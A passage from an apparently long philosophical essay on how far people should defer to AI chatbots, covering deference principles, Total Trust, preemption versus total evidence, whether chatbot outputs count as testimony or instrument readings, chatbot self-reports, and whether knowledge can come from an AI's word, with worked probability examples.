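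The principle goes wrong if she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks. The patient who had read an article (0.7) and consulted a chatbot with separate evidence (0.8) should have ended up at 0.90, and by deferring she would have thrown the article away. For such cases the philosopher Adam Elga proposed treating the expert as a "guru" and adopting the credence it would have if it also knew her extra evidence, E:

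P(H given E, and given that the expert's credence in H given E is x) = x.

She then relies on the expert's skill at judging evidence without assuming that it has seen all of it. She can usually type the evidence into a chatbot and see its answer, whereas she often has to guess how a human expert would answer.

### Experts who are unsure of themselves

The deference principle also fails when an expert is unsure what its own credence is. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues call such experts "modest" in *Deference Done Better* (2021). Suppose the patient's credence that the medicine interacts is 0.5, and she knows that the chatbot's is 0.9 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't. The chatbot knows this too, but doesn't know which of the two credences it has. If she learns that its credence is 0.9, she can infer that the medicine interacts, so her own credence should be 1, not 0.9. Language models may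 well be modest in this sense, since different measures of their confidence often disagree.

A popular repair is to adopt the credence the expert would have after learning what its own credence was. This gives the right answer here, but it allows deference to experts who are always wrong. Suppose the chatbot's credence that the medicine interacts is 0.2 when it does and 0.8 when it doesn't. If the chatbot learned that its credence was 0.2, it could work out that the medicine interacts, so the patient satisfies the repaired principle. Yet if she used the chatbot's actual credences to bet at even odds, she would lose every time.

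Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions. A person defers to an expert if, whatever choice she faces, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's credences decide as by using her own. The patient should therefore defer to the first chatbot, which would win every even-money bet for her, but not to the second. They prove that this test is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

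her estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t.

One half of the proof is short. Suppose the condition fails because she expects an investment to return only $90 when the expert expects it to return $100 or more. Suppose also that the choice is between this investment and a fixed payment just under $100. The expert will choose the investment when its estimate is at least $100 and otherwise take the payment. She expects to do better by always taking the payment, so she would rather decide for herself.

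The condition has to cover quantities as well as probabilities. In one example from Dorst and colleagues, a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which of three possibilities is actual. The expert might have any of three sets of credences, all of which favour the bet. The person trusts the expert's probability for every proposition, but her own credences in the three possibilities are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so she expects to lose 0.26 by letting the expert decide. They also show that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by any reasonable measure.

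Most experts are worth consulting only on some questions. When the test covers a single question, a person can pass it without copying the expert's credence, even if the expert is certain of its own credence. Suppose the patient expects the following from a chatbot.

| Chatbot's credence in an interaction | How often she expects it | How often the medicine then interacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
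| 0.8 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 10% |

Her own credence is 0.46. For any bet on the interaction, she expects to do at least as well by letting the chatbot decide as by deciding now herself. But the chatbot is overconfident when its credence is 0.8, so her own credence should be 0.7 if she hears that figure. She can do better still by learning the chatbot's credence, correcting it and then choosing for herself.

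### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate political authority's orders replace a citizen's own reasons for acting. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief in 2012. On her view, called preemption, a person who learns what an authority believes should believe it too, and should do so because the authority believes it, not because of her own reasons (Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). On the rival total evidence view, the authority's judgement is strong evidence, but the person should weigh it with everything else she knows.

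The main argument for preemption appeals to the authority's track record:

1. If a person always adopts the authority's judgement, she will be right as often as the authority is.
2. If she sometimes does anything else, she will be right less often.
3. So she will be right most often if she always adopts the authority's judgement.

The first premise is hard to dispute. To test the second, suppose a person is right about 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions and an AI about 90%, with independent errors. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens in

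0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34

of cases. The AI is right in 0.27 / 0.34, or 79%, of these. If she overrides it in a share f of their disagreements, without any special insight into which ones, her accuracy is 0.90 − 0.20f. Overriding it half the time lowers her accuracy to 80%, and always overriding it brings her back to 70%.

So she should adopt the AI's verdicts but still take her own opinion into account. When she and the AI agree, they are right in 0.63 / 0.66, or 95%, of cases. Her credence in the AI's answer should be 0.95 if she had reached the same answer and 0.79 if she had not. Someone who let the AI's verdict replace her reasons would have a credence of 0.90 either way. Her average Brier score would be 0.090, which is worse than the 0.084 of someone who took both opinions into account. The second premise is true here for yes-or-no verdicts but false for credences.

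Katherine Dormandy similarly objects to preemption, arguing that an authority's word together with an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's word alone. Preemptionists reply that the authority has usually considered the layperson's reasons already, so a layperson who adds them to the authority's word counts them twice. But even if her evidence usually overlaps a lot with the authority's, that is a reason to give her own opinion little weight rather than none.

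The philosopher Arnon Keren has pointed out that she could also suspend judgement whenever she and the authority disagree. In the example, she would then have false beliefs about 3% of the questions instead of 10%, but would give up true beliefs about the 27% on which only the AI was right. By the threshold formula W / (R + W), this is worth doing only if a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true one is good.

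### The broken leg

A person gains by overriding the AI only if she can pick out cases in which it is more likely to be wrong than right. When they disagree, the odds are 27 to 7 that the AI is right, so whatever prompts her to override it must be about four times as likely to occur when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

A famous example from the psychologist Paul Meehl easily meets this standard. A formula based on a man's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an acquaintance knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula's track record comes from ordinary evenings, so it is a poor guide to this one. Elga's rule works well here, because under it the acquaintance should adopt the credence the formula would give if it included the broken leg. If people who go to the cinema are a hundredth as likely to have just broken a leg as people who stay at home,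 the odds fall from 9 to 0.09, and the probability from 0.9 to about 0.08.

However, people may think they know a decisive fact when they don't. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time has a "broken leg" on 2% of all questions, where she knows that the AI is wrong. If she overrides it only then, her accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. In their other disagreements, the AI is right 84% of the time. If she also overrides it in three of those for every two genuine cases, her accuracy falls slightly below 90%.

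She also has to understand what her fact shows. In 2021 the philosopher S. E. Bokros gave the example of an amateur detective who, after the chief inspector has named a suspect, finds a clue that seems to incriminate someone else. Given everything in the inspector's files, the clue might count against the inspector's suspect instead. A patient who knows about an unusual symptom may be in the same position, whereas anyone can see why a broken leg matters. She should usually tell the chatbot about the symptom and ask again, preferably without revealing which answer she favours.

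Preemptionists have tried to accommodate such cases by limiting an authority's domain. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear night and can't see it. They allow her to weigh what she sees against the prediction, but say that the question has now left the astronomer's domain because her method of answering it is at least as good as the astronomer's. Jäger objects that if she had seen the comet, the astronomer would apparently have lost authority because the prediction was confirmed. Limiting authority in this way also makes preemption much less useful. If an AI's authority ends wherever a user knows better, she still needs her own evidence to work out where that is.

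A person also needs her own judgement to recognise outrageous advice. In a standard example, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski says the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Bovens and Hartmann's formula gives the same result. Suppose the patient's trust in the doctor is 0.99 and her credence that she needs so many pills is one in a million. If even one unreliable doctor in a hundred would give this advice, her trust should fall to about 0.01. But she can reach this conclusion only by using her own opinion about the pills, so her own reasons must count at some stage.

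### Deferring by default

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that preemption, in which another's judgement replaces a person's own reasons, is riskier with AI systems than with human experts. Because an AI is so often right, users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. An AI system that selects what people read can make its own mistakes hard to notice. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis gives up her own medical reasons without getting any others.

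Lange therefore defends a total evidence view. When a recognised AI authority gives an answer, the user should withhold or reconsider her deference on any of four grounds:

- Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- Signs of unreliability: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
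- New evidence: the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she should defer. Lange adds that people who have to look out for these problems will keep more of their own expertise. That seems plausible, and it matters because a doctor who has lost her skills will be worse at noticing when the system is wrong. This gives the doctor a reason to keep practising, but not to put more weight on her own view of today's X-ray.

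In practice, this rule is hard to distinguish from preemption with exceptions. Grundmann, a preemptionist, already lets a layperson reject a supposed authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if the authority has made a logical mistake, or if the claim has false implications in another field. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* also defends preemption but allows disagreement in a limited range of cases. Lange's first three grounds concern whether the system deserves deference on the question at all, and preemptionists can accept them. Only the fourth lets the user's own evidence about the question count, and it covers the broken-leg cases that preemptionists try to handle by narrowing the authority's domain.

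When none of the four grounds applies, both views recommend believing the AI. Lange describes the AI's output as one reason to weigh alongside others, but the rule gives the user's own reasons no weight unless the AI has missed them. A fuller total evidence view would distinguish the user who already agreed with the AI (0.95) from the one who didn't (0.79). The second user has more reason to seek another opinion.

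The rule also doesn't say what a user should do after withholding deference. If an AI has a known bias that lowers its accuracy on some questions from 90% to 80%, a user who is right 70% of the time should trust it less but still adopt its answers. If two equally accurate AIs disagree and everyone's errors are independent, the two answers cancel out, and she should go with her own view. She should treat the grounds for doubt as evidence about how accurate the AI is on this question, and compare that with her own accuracy.

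Bokros offers a formula for uncertainty about who knows better:

new credence = w × the expert's credence + (1 − w) × one's own credence,

where w is one's credence that the expert is better placed to judge. If the patient's credence in an interaction is 0.2, the chatbot's is 0.8 and w is 0.9, her new credence is 0.74. Full deference is the special case in which w is 1. Bokros concludes that accuracy favours the total evidence view in nearly all cases, because people are almost never certain that someone else knows better. The practical difference is often tiny, though. If w is 0.99, the patient's new credence is 0.794, almost the same as the chatbot's.

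The formula assumes that the patient has no evidence the expert lacks, as Bokros acknowledges. An average of 0.7 and 0.8 cannot reach the 0.90 that the patient's article and the chatbot together justified. The model also leaves out the value of understanding. Jäger points out that good teachers usually want students to see how the reasons fit together, not just to adopt the right answer. A student who copies a chatbot's correct solution gains a true belief but may be no better at solving the next problem.

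### Can an AI be an authority at all?

Some philosophers object to calling any AI an epistemic authority, meaning someone or something whose superior position on a subject calls for deference. They usually argue that an authority must know or understand its subject much better than a novice, and that language models don't know or understand anything because they have no beliefs. Rico Hauswald replied in 2025 that users relate to these systems much as novices relate to experts. He changes the definition of authority instead of denying that the systems are authorities or granting that they have beliefs. On his revised account, a user defers to a system by treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to settle what she believes, and this is appropriate if the outputs are reliably connected to the truth.

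Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives two arguments against this proposal. The first is that language models are "bullshit machines", a term that draws on the philosophical use of "bullshit" for talk that is indifferent to the truth. The second is that they can't take responsibility for their outputs or be held accountable for them. Hauswald answered in the journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective under the title *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

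Whether a chatbot deserves deference depends on how its answers vary with the facts, not on whether it cares about the truth. A thermometer is indifferent to the truth too. Accountability matters more than whether it cares. A doctor who might lose her licence has a reason to be careful, and patients can rely on that without knowing her error rate. Users of a system that has nothing to lose need other grounds for thinking it accurate, such as tests of its performance or the accountability of its developer.

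*Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, argues instead that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack however accurate their predictions are. But a person who uses such a system skilfully can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. This fits a doctor who can question a diagnostic program and judge its answers. It fits less well when a patient reads out a chatbot's correct answer, because she adds no understanding of her own.

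Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that comparing AI with human experts is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the word "authority" should cover. The deference principle and Total Trust require only that the AI's estimates relate to the truth in the right way. Neither requires the AI to understand anything or gives it a right to be believed.

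AI systems have improved greatly since some of these papers appeared. Lange cites a 2024 report that AI still struggled with complex reasoning and competition-level mathematics, but ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra has since settled nine open conjectures. This makes it harder to claim that AI systems show no intellectual abilities, whether or not they understand anything. Lange's complaint that AI systems show no hesitation or accessible reasoning is also out of date. Many chatbots now express doubt and write out their reasoning, although neither reliably shows whether they are right.

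Lange's other claim, that few systems qualify as authorities, is more convincing because it depends on validation as well as ability. To qualify, a system must be consistently accurate in its domain, and users must be able to check its reliability and notice when something has gone wrong. Lange thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. A general chatbot may be more capable than any of them, but it answers questions in thousands of fields, and nobody has tested it in most of them.

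When a system's accuracy is well established, the more accurate it is, the stronger the reason a person needs to override it. If the AI in the earlier example were right 97% of the time instead of 90%, it would be right in 93% of its disagreements with the person who is right 70% of the time. She would need a reason about 14 times as likely to arise when the AI is wrong as when it is right to override it sensibly. A broken leg would still be enough, but a feeling that the answer looks odd probably would not.

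## Is what an AI says testimony, or a reading from an instrument?

The case for deferring to an AI rests on evidence that it is accurate. People often believe one another with much less evidence. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel usually believes the answer, although she knows nothing about the stranger's track record. Philosophers call it testimony when a speaker tells someone that something is so and the hearer believes it on the speaker's word.

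The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two views of when a belief based on testimony is justified. According to Presumptive Right, a hearer may believe a speaker unless the hearer has information suggesting the statement is false or unlikely to be true. According to Positive Reasons, the hearer also needs evidence that the speaker is reliable, and this evidence can't ultimately come from other people's word.

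No such presumption applies to instruments. Believing a thermometer requires evidence that it, or thermometers in general, can be relied on to be accurate. So if Presumptive Right is correct, the patient is entitled to believe a chatbot she has never used before if its answers are testimony, but she first needs evidence of its accuracy if they are instrument readings. If Positive Reasons is correct, the classification matters much less, because believing a person also requires evidence that they are reliable.

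Even if chatbots testify, the default right to believe testimony may not extend to them. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid defended that right by arguing that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and that hearers have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Training may give a chatbot something like a disposition to tell the truth. But the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were little better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, so Reid's claim about hearers looks weak when the speaker is a chatbot.

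### The argument against AI testimony

The usual case against AI testimony has three premises:

1. Testimony requires assertion.
2. Assertion requires certain intentions, or being answerable for what one says.
3. AI systems have no such intentions and are not answerable.

It follows that AI systems don't testify. Philosophers have challenged every premise.

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, propose a category of "quasi-testimony", which covers some machine outputs without treating machines as people. They list four differences between human and machine speech, including that machines are never playful and that they follow a script in a restricted setting. This describes a railway announcement well, but not current chatbots, which can write humorous verse. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends AI testimony outright and considers the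 intermediate category unnecessary. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that present models can't assert, but it also describes a reply open to their defenders, which is that a sentence can perhaps pass on knowledge as long as some state carrying the information reliably causes it. If so, it might not matter to the hearer that the model hasn't truly asserted anything.

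The second premise comes in two versions. On the philosopher Paul Grice's influential account of the intentions involved, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in the hearer, intend the hearer to recognise this, and intend that recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for believing. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) consider a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She may well lack such complicated intentions, but her answer is at least close to an assertion. Williams and Bayne conclude that assertion develops by degrees and call both toddlers and chatbots "proto-asserters".

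The other version concerns answerability. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. On their account, a speaker is open to sanction when others keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users report enough wrong readings. It responds to its reputation, but it has no interests that a bad reputation could harm, so it doesn't assert anything. They think chatbots trained on human feedback are in much the same position.

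In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong. If the last engineer at a remote weather station dies and nobody takes over, the station's readings are still good evidence of the temperature.

The company behind a chatbot doesn't seem to be the real speaker, because nobody there has a view about the patient's medicine and the company hasn't endorsed everything the chatbot might write. If a father sends his young daughter to buy flour, he makes the request and she only delivers it. Williams and Bayne point out that a chatbot could be a messenger in this way only if someone were in the father's position.

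Objections to the third premise appeal to models' behavior and internal workings. Chatbots defend, explain and withdraw their claims, as people do when they make assertions. Researchers have also found patterns of activation that start or stop a task, such as translating into Spanish, and Williams and Bayne suggest that these work somewhat like intentions. Models also seem to have learned the rules of assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested what several models predicted a character would say in various situations. Overall, their predictions best matched a speaker who asserts only what she believes. With one exception, the models didn't predict that the character would say something just because it was true.

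None of this shows that a chatbot is answerable in Butlin and Viebahn's sense. In a 2025 lecture, Schlangen set out the argument that language models don't assert, because assertion requires personhood and they aren't persons. He put beside it the reverse argument that language models do assert, so they must be persons. A third possibility is that assertion doesn't require personhood. We can't work out which of these claims to give up just from the validity of the arguments. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict. This is probably right, so the patient can't decide how much to believe the chatbot by looking up the definition of "assertion".

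### A thermometer, a search engine and a chatbot

The alternative is to treat AI systems as instruments. Ernest Sosa argues that people can learn from an instrument because it is reliable, meaning that what it indicates within its proper range is generally true. Sanford Goldberg adds that speakers are subject to standards that don't apply to clocks, so a clock that shows the wrong time is merely broken, but a speaker who gives the wrong time without looking has been careless.

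A thermometer clearly fits this view. It measures one quantity over a known range, its owner can check it against another thermometer, and it can't respond to arguments.

A search engine is harder to classify because it ranks pages and also leads people to testimony. The ranking is an instrument's output, and one can measure how often the top result is relevant. But the patient who clicks on a hospital's page about grapefruit juice then relies on the testimony of whoever wrote it, which the search engine helped her find but did not give.

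A chatbot combines the two. It is trained on the claims of many authors and produces new sentences that none of them wrote, so there is often no identifiable author to rely on. It also responds to challenges. Suppose the patient is 80% confident in its "yes" and challenges it. If it stands by 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, then standing by this answer has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and raises her confidence to 90%. Backing down has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.6, or 1/6, and lowers her confidence to 40%. If a chatbot backs down half the time whether it is right or wrong, its backing down should not change her confidence.

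Arguing back therefore gives the patient a kind of evidence that a thermometer can't, but only if the chatbot's corrections depend on the facts. It doesn't show that the chatbot is careful or careless in Goldberg's sense. One could call the chatbot an unusually informative instrument, but that description becomes strained when the chatbot offers a reason that the patient can assess for herself. She may then believe the conclusion because the argument is good, without relying on the chatbot's word or record.

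### Between speaker and instrument

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) avoids the dispute over definitions by treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as an engineer might use a scale model of a river. The comparison supports a conclusion about an AI if the AI shares certain features with a human testifier, those features are what makes the conclusion true of the human, and no known difference between the two stops them from making it true of the AI.

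Suppose a layperson has to choose between two AI systems that disagree. With human experts, she would look at their track records, their possible biases and whether other experts agree. These checks help her judge who is likely to be right, and Bell argues that they work for AI systems too, whether or not the systems have intentions. They are less suited to questions about how a system works inside, such as whether a particular kind of training makes its answers trustworthy.

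The comparison with human experts needs care even in Bell's favourable cases. Agreement among nine human experts can be strong evidence, but the nine language models in Kohli's study were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Bell allows for adjusting the comparison to fit the machine, and here one could imagine nine experts who all studied at the same school from the same books.

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues instead that a language model represents appropriate text rather than the world, because developers train it on text and then adjust it towards the kinds of text they consider appropriate. On this account, a conversation with a chatbot is a game of make-believe in which the chatbot's outputs help the user imagine how an exchange with a helpful expert would go. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, had already proposed a similar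 view. The text can stop being fiction when someone adopts it, for instance by sending a generated email under their own name.

The make-believe view explains how people can talk to chatbots without believing that anyone is there, but it has more trouble explaining why they learn so much from the conversation. Ruyant compares taking a chatbot's outputs as being about the world to using a map of Lisbon in Brussels. Such a map would be useless, whereas good chatbots answer most factual questions correctly. Developers now also train models on whether their code runs or their proofs check, and let them consult live sources. Ruyant's account applies less well to these systems, because what they write depends on more than whether the text is appropriate.

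In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) accepts that a chatbot's output can be a move in a game but points out that the same words can be false about the world. On this account, language models inherit the products of human testimony but lack the standing of a speaker who takes responsibility for a claim. The inheritance can still be valuable. If doctors once thought a medicine was safe with grapefruit juice and later corrected the mistake, the correction may survive in the training text and shape the chatbot's answer. But if regulators issue a warning today, it can't affect the answer unless the chatbot can look it up or someone else corrects the answer.

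Reynolds illustrates the difference with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory might base this sentence on calibrated equipment, and its records and later tests could expose an error. A language model working from text alone might write the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases and may be true in both, but only the laboratory has a way to find out if it is false.

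This account predicts that models will reproduce the general content of a well-documented subject more accurately than exact quotations, author lists and reference numbers, which are the details people use to check testimony. It also predicts that access to records will help with those details but not with questions that need a new measurement. Reynolds describes experiments that could test the wider theory but has not yet run them on real systems.

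### When a chatbot describes itself

Deciding whether to treat an AI system as a speaker or an instrument is hardest when it reports its own inner states. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues that people apply a double standard. On most subjects, they treat a chatbot as an informant whose claims they can challenge and whose corrections they can accept. They will consider whether it is right that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, but if it says it finds a problem interesting, they dismiss the remark as something it is "just saying", as though the chatbot were merely a source of data. Petruzella suspects that they make this exception because taking such reports seriously might create moral obligations.

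Defenders of the distinction reply that reliability differs by subject. Most people are more reliable about which music they like than about politics, so it is consistent to believe a friend about one and not the other. A chatbot's information about the Battle of Hastings goes back to historians who examined the evidence, but it learned about feelings from people describing their own, which gives it the vocabulary but no information about itself.

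Petruzella answers that nobody can trace human reports of pain back to outside evidence either. People credit one another with direct access to their own minds, and whether AI systems have anything similar is disputed. Petruzella adds that people believe chatbots about history mainly because they can check the answers, and that researchers might find indirect checks on self-reports, such as whether they match a model's internal activations. This is a fair point, but it partly supports the other side, because people have checked a great many historical answers and very few reports of feelings, so for now they have good reason to trust the historical answers more. They also take some self-reports seriously, such as stated confidence, which researchers can compare with how often the model is right.

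*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sets out tests for when a machine's statements about itself should count as evidence. One test is whether a statement changes when researchers alter the state it is meant to describe. Neither claims nor denials of consciousness passed all the tests. When a model writes that it is afraid of being shut down, one can trace the words to its training, but nobody has shown that they depend on any fear. The test of whether words change with the state still applies if, as some philosophers argue, "I'm in pain" expresses pain, as a groan does, instead of reporting it. A groan is evidence of pain only because people groan more when they are hurt.

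Petruzella's stronger complaint is that people accept a chatbot's denials that it has feelings at face value but explain away its affirmations as products of training. Probability theory supports this complaint. If the only answers are yes and no, and "no" is more likely from a system without feelings than from one with them, then "yes" is more likely from a system with feelings. Anyone who counts denials as evidence against feelings must therefore count affirmations as at least some evidence for them.

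The two answers need not have equal weight, although Petruzella proposes treating them that way at first. Suppose developers train a chatbot to deny having feelings, and it does so 99% of the time if it has none and 98% of the time if it has some. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.99 in favour of feelings, or about 0.99, and should barely change our confidence that the chatbot has them. An affirmation has a ratio of 0.02 / 0.01, or 2. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If training alone determines what the chatbot writes, both ratios are 1.

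### The same likelihood ratio under either label

A "yes" with a likelihood ratio of 9 should multiply the patient's odds by 9, whether it comes from a doctor, a chatbot or a test strip. Calling the answer testimony or a reading doesn't change its weight.

The label can still influence how much she trusts the source at the start. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a default right to believe speakers amounts to permission to start with a high credence that the source is reliable. Suppose her credence that an interaction exists is 0.3, and an unreliable source would answer "yes" half the time. A "yes" raises her credence to 0.89 if her initial trust in the source is 0.9, but only to 0.44 if that trust is 0.3. With a long enough record of checked answers, both starting points would lead to nearly the same estimate of reliability.

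Motives matter because they affect how a source's answers depend on the truth. Suppose the medicine's manufacturer runs the chatbot and makes it answer "no interaction" half the time regardless of the facts, and honestly with 90% accuracy the rest of the time. As with a flatterer's agreement, the favoured answer loses most of its weight. A "no" lowers the patient's credence in an interaction from 0.2 to 0.13, instead of to 0.03. A "yes" keeps its likelihood ratio of 9, since the manufacturer has no reason to fake one.

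Answerability works in a similar way. If complaints lead the developer to find and fix errors, and the chatbot's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% whichever answer is correct, the ratio for a "yes" rises from 9 to 19. Whether the chatbot minds the complaints doesn't affect this calculation. If the patient already knows how often the chatbot answers "yes" when medicines like hers interact and how often it does so when they don't, learning who runs it or who answers for its mistakes should not change her credence unless it suggests that those rates don't apply to her question.

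## Can a person come to know something because an AI said it?

The patient may be 95% sure that her medicine interacts with grapefruit juice, and be right, without knowing that it does. One well-known principle suggests that a chatbot's word alone can't give her that knowledge.

Counter-closure for testimony is the principle that a hearer can know something solely from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. It seems natural because people can't pass on what they don't have. Its supporters also compare testimony with memory, since nobody can remember today a fact that she never knew in the first place. Applied to AI, the principle yields a short argument:

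1. A person can know something solely on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it.
2. AI systems don't know anything.
3. So no one can know anything solely on an AI system's word.

The conclusion covers only beliefs that rest solely on a chatbot's testimony. It doesn't cover a patient who goes on to read the leaflet in the box, because she no longer relies on the chatbot alone. It also doesn't cover what people learn from instruments. People learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it doesn't know the temperature, and Carter and Nickel point out in *On Testimony and Transmission* that this remains true if an instrument gives its readings in ordinary language. Philosophers still dispute whether a chatbot's answers are readings or assertions. If they are readings, the argument doesn't apply to them.

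### Do AI systems know anything?

Knowing something normally involves believing it, so anyone who denies that language models have beliefs will also deny that they know anything. Even if models do have beliefs, we still have to say what else knowledge requires. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) works out what five philosophical definitions would require of a language model. The least demanding defines knowledge as true belief. A second also requires the belief to be justified, a third requires it to come from an intellectual virtue such as a concern for truth, and a fourth requires it to help the believer make correct predictions. The fifth, which follows Timothy Williamson, treats knowledge as a basic state that we can't break down into belief plus something else.

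Whether a model knows something depends largely on how knowledge is defined. If Smolin and Wilder's experiment shows that the strongest models have beliefs about kidney disease, then those models know a good deal if knowledge is just true belief. Whether their beliefs are justified depends on whether justification requires only that a reliable process produced them, or also that the believer can see what supports them. The virtue definition is the hardest for a model to meet because it seems to require motives.

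Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models don't currently know anything, 11% said that they do, and about a third took neither side. A 2024 survey of some fifty philosophers can't settle the matter, but philosophers evidently don't agree on premise 2. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argued against crediting language models with knowledge in the traditional sense of justified true belief.

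Even if the chatbot knows about the medicine's interaction, the patient might not come to know about it from the chatbot. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin tells him. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but he would have done so even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was joking. Lackey therefore denies that Quinn knows Kevin is moving. A user who would believe anything a chatbot wrote is in the same position as Quinn.

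### The teacher who doesn't believe her own lesson

Lackey's best-known case challenges counter-closure itself. Stella teaches nine-year-olds and believes in creationism on faith. She accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it, and thinks teachers have a duty to present what the evidence supports. So she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. They now seem to know this, although Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

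One might reply that Stella at least has excellent evidence for what she says. But in another of Lackey's cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the speaker believes what she says without being justified. An eye doctor tells Persia that her drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is wrong this time, but she has no reason to think so. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred about it. Persia should have distrusted her eyes, so she didn't know there was a badger. Fred, who has never heard about the drops, apparently does come to know it.

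The argument about AI needs a speaker who lacks both belief and justification. In *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, Baggio imagines one, a diagnostic program called HealthBot-X. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and bouts of paralysis for over five years, and no specialist can say why. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into the program, which suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors review the output, form their belief about his condition from it alone, and later confirm it. Baggio argues that they gain knowledge from the program just as the children gain it from Stella, since in both cases the source handles reliable information competently and the hearer has good grounds to accept what it provides.

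Critics of this kind of case object that the speaker only passes information along. They say the children learn from the biologists who wrote Stella's books, and Tom's doctors learn from the medical literature or the antibody test. Baggio gives two replies, both adapted from Lackey. First, the biologists might have been creationists too, and it would be odd if that stopped anyone from learning from them. Second, if Stella had believed in evolution, everyone would credit her with teaching it to the children, so refusing her the credit because she doesn't believe it assumes the principle in dispute.

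The second reply is weaker than it looks, because some speakers do only pass on what someone else has said. Carter and Nickel describe a man with laryngitis whose eight-year-old son phones the internet company for him and repeats its instructions word for word. The father learns how to fix his router from a boy who understands none of it. Defenders of counter-closure call this hearsay and say that the father's real source is the company. A chatbot that copies out a warning from an official leaflet is like the boy. In an abstract published by UC Irvine (2026), Ted Mark extends the idea to chatbots in general, treating a language model's output as an indirect report of what some authority would say in reply to the prompt. But when a program finds a diagnosis that no doctor had considered for a patient, it has no earlier statement about that patient to repeat.

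Baggio holds that HealthBot-X could give Stella's lesson, or Stella could give its diagnosis, without changing what the hearers gain. But Stella knows that the evidence favours evolution, she chose her books because of it, and she could spot a slip in her notes and correct it the next day. Her lesson is reliable because of what she knows, even though she doesn't know its conclusion. Baggio simply stipulates that HealthBot-X is reliable. So the parallel shows that hearers can learn from a source that lacks the relevant belief if it is as dependable as Stella, but it doesn't show that any real system is that dependable.

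Tom's doctors are also a less clear example than the children. Their expertise lets them judge whether the suggested diagnosis fits the symptoms, so they may not be relying solely on the program. And before the antibody test came back, a careful doctor would probably have said she suspected that Tom had the syndrome, not that she knew it.

The corresponding principle about inference, that a person can know a conclusion she draws from a premise only if she knows the premise, also has problems. In a case from the philosopher Ted Warfield, a man reads 2:58 on his watch and concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. The time is actually 2:57, so his premise is false, yet he surely knows that he isn't late. On Baggio's account, he knows this because he could easily have relied on the true premise that it was about 2:58. Similarly, if a chatbot tells the patient that grapefruit juice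 triples the level of her medicine in the blood, and the true factor is 2.9, she can still know that the two interact. If the chatbot had confused her medicine with another one, and both happened to interact with grapefruit, she couldn't easily have relied on a true premise instead, so she wouldn't know.

### Must anyone in the chain know?

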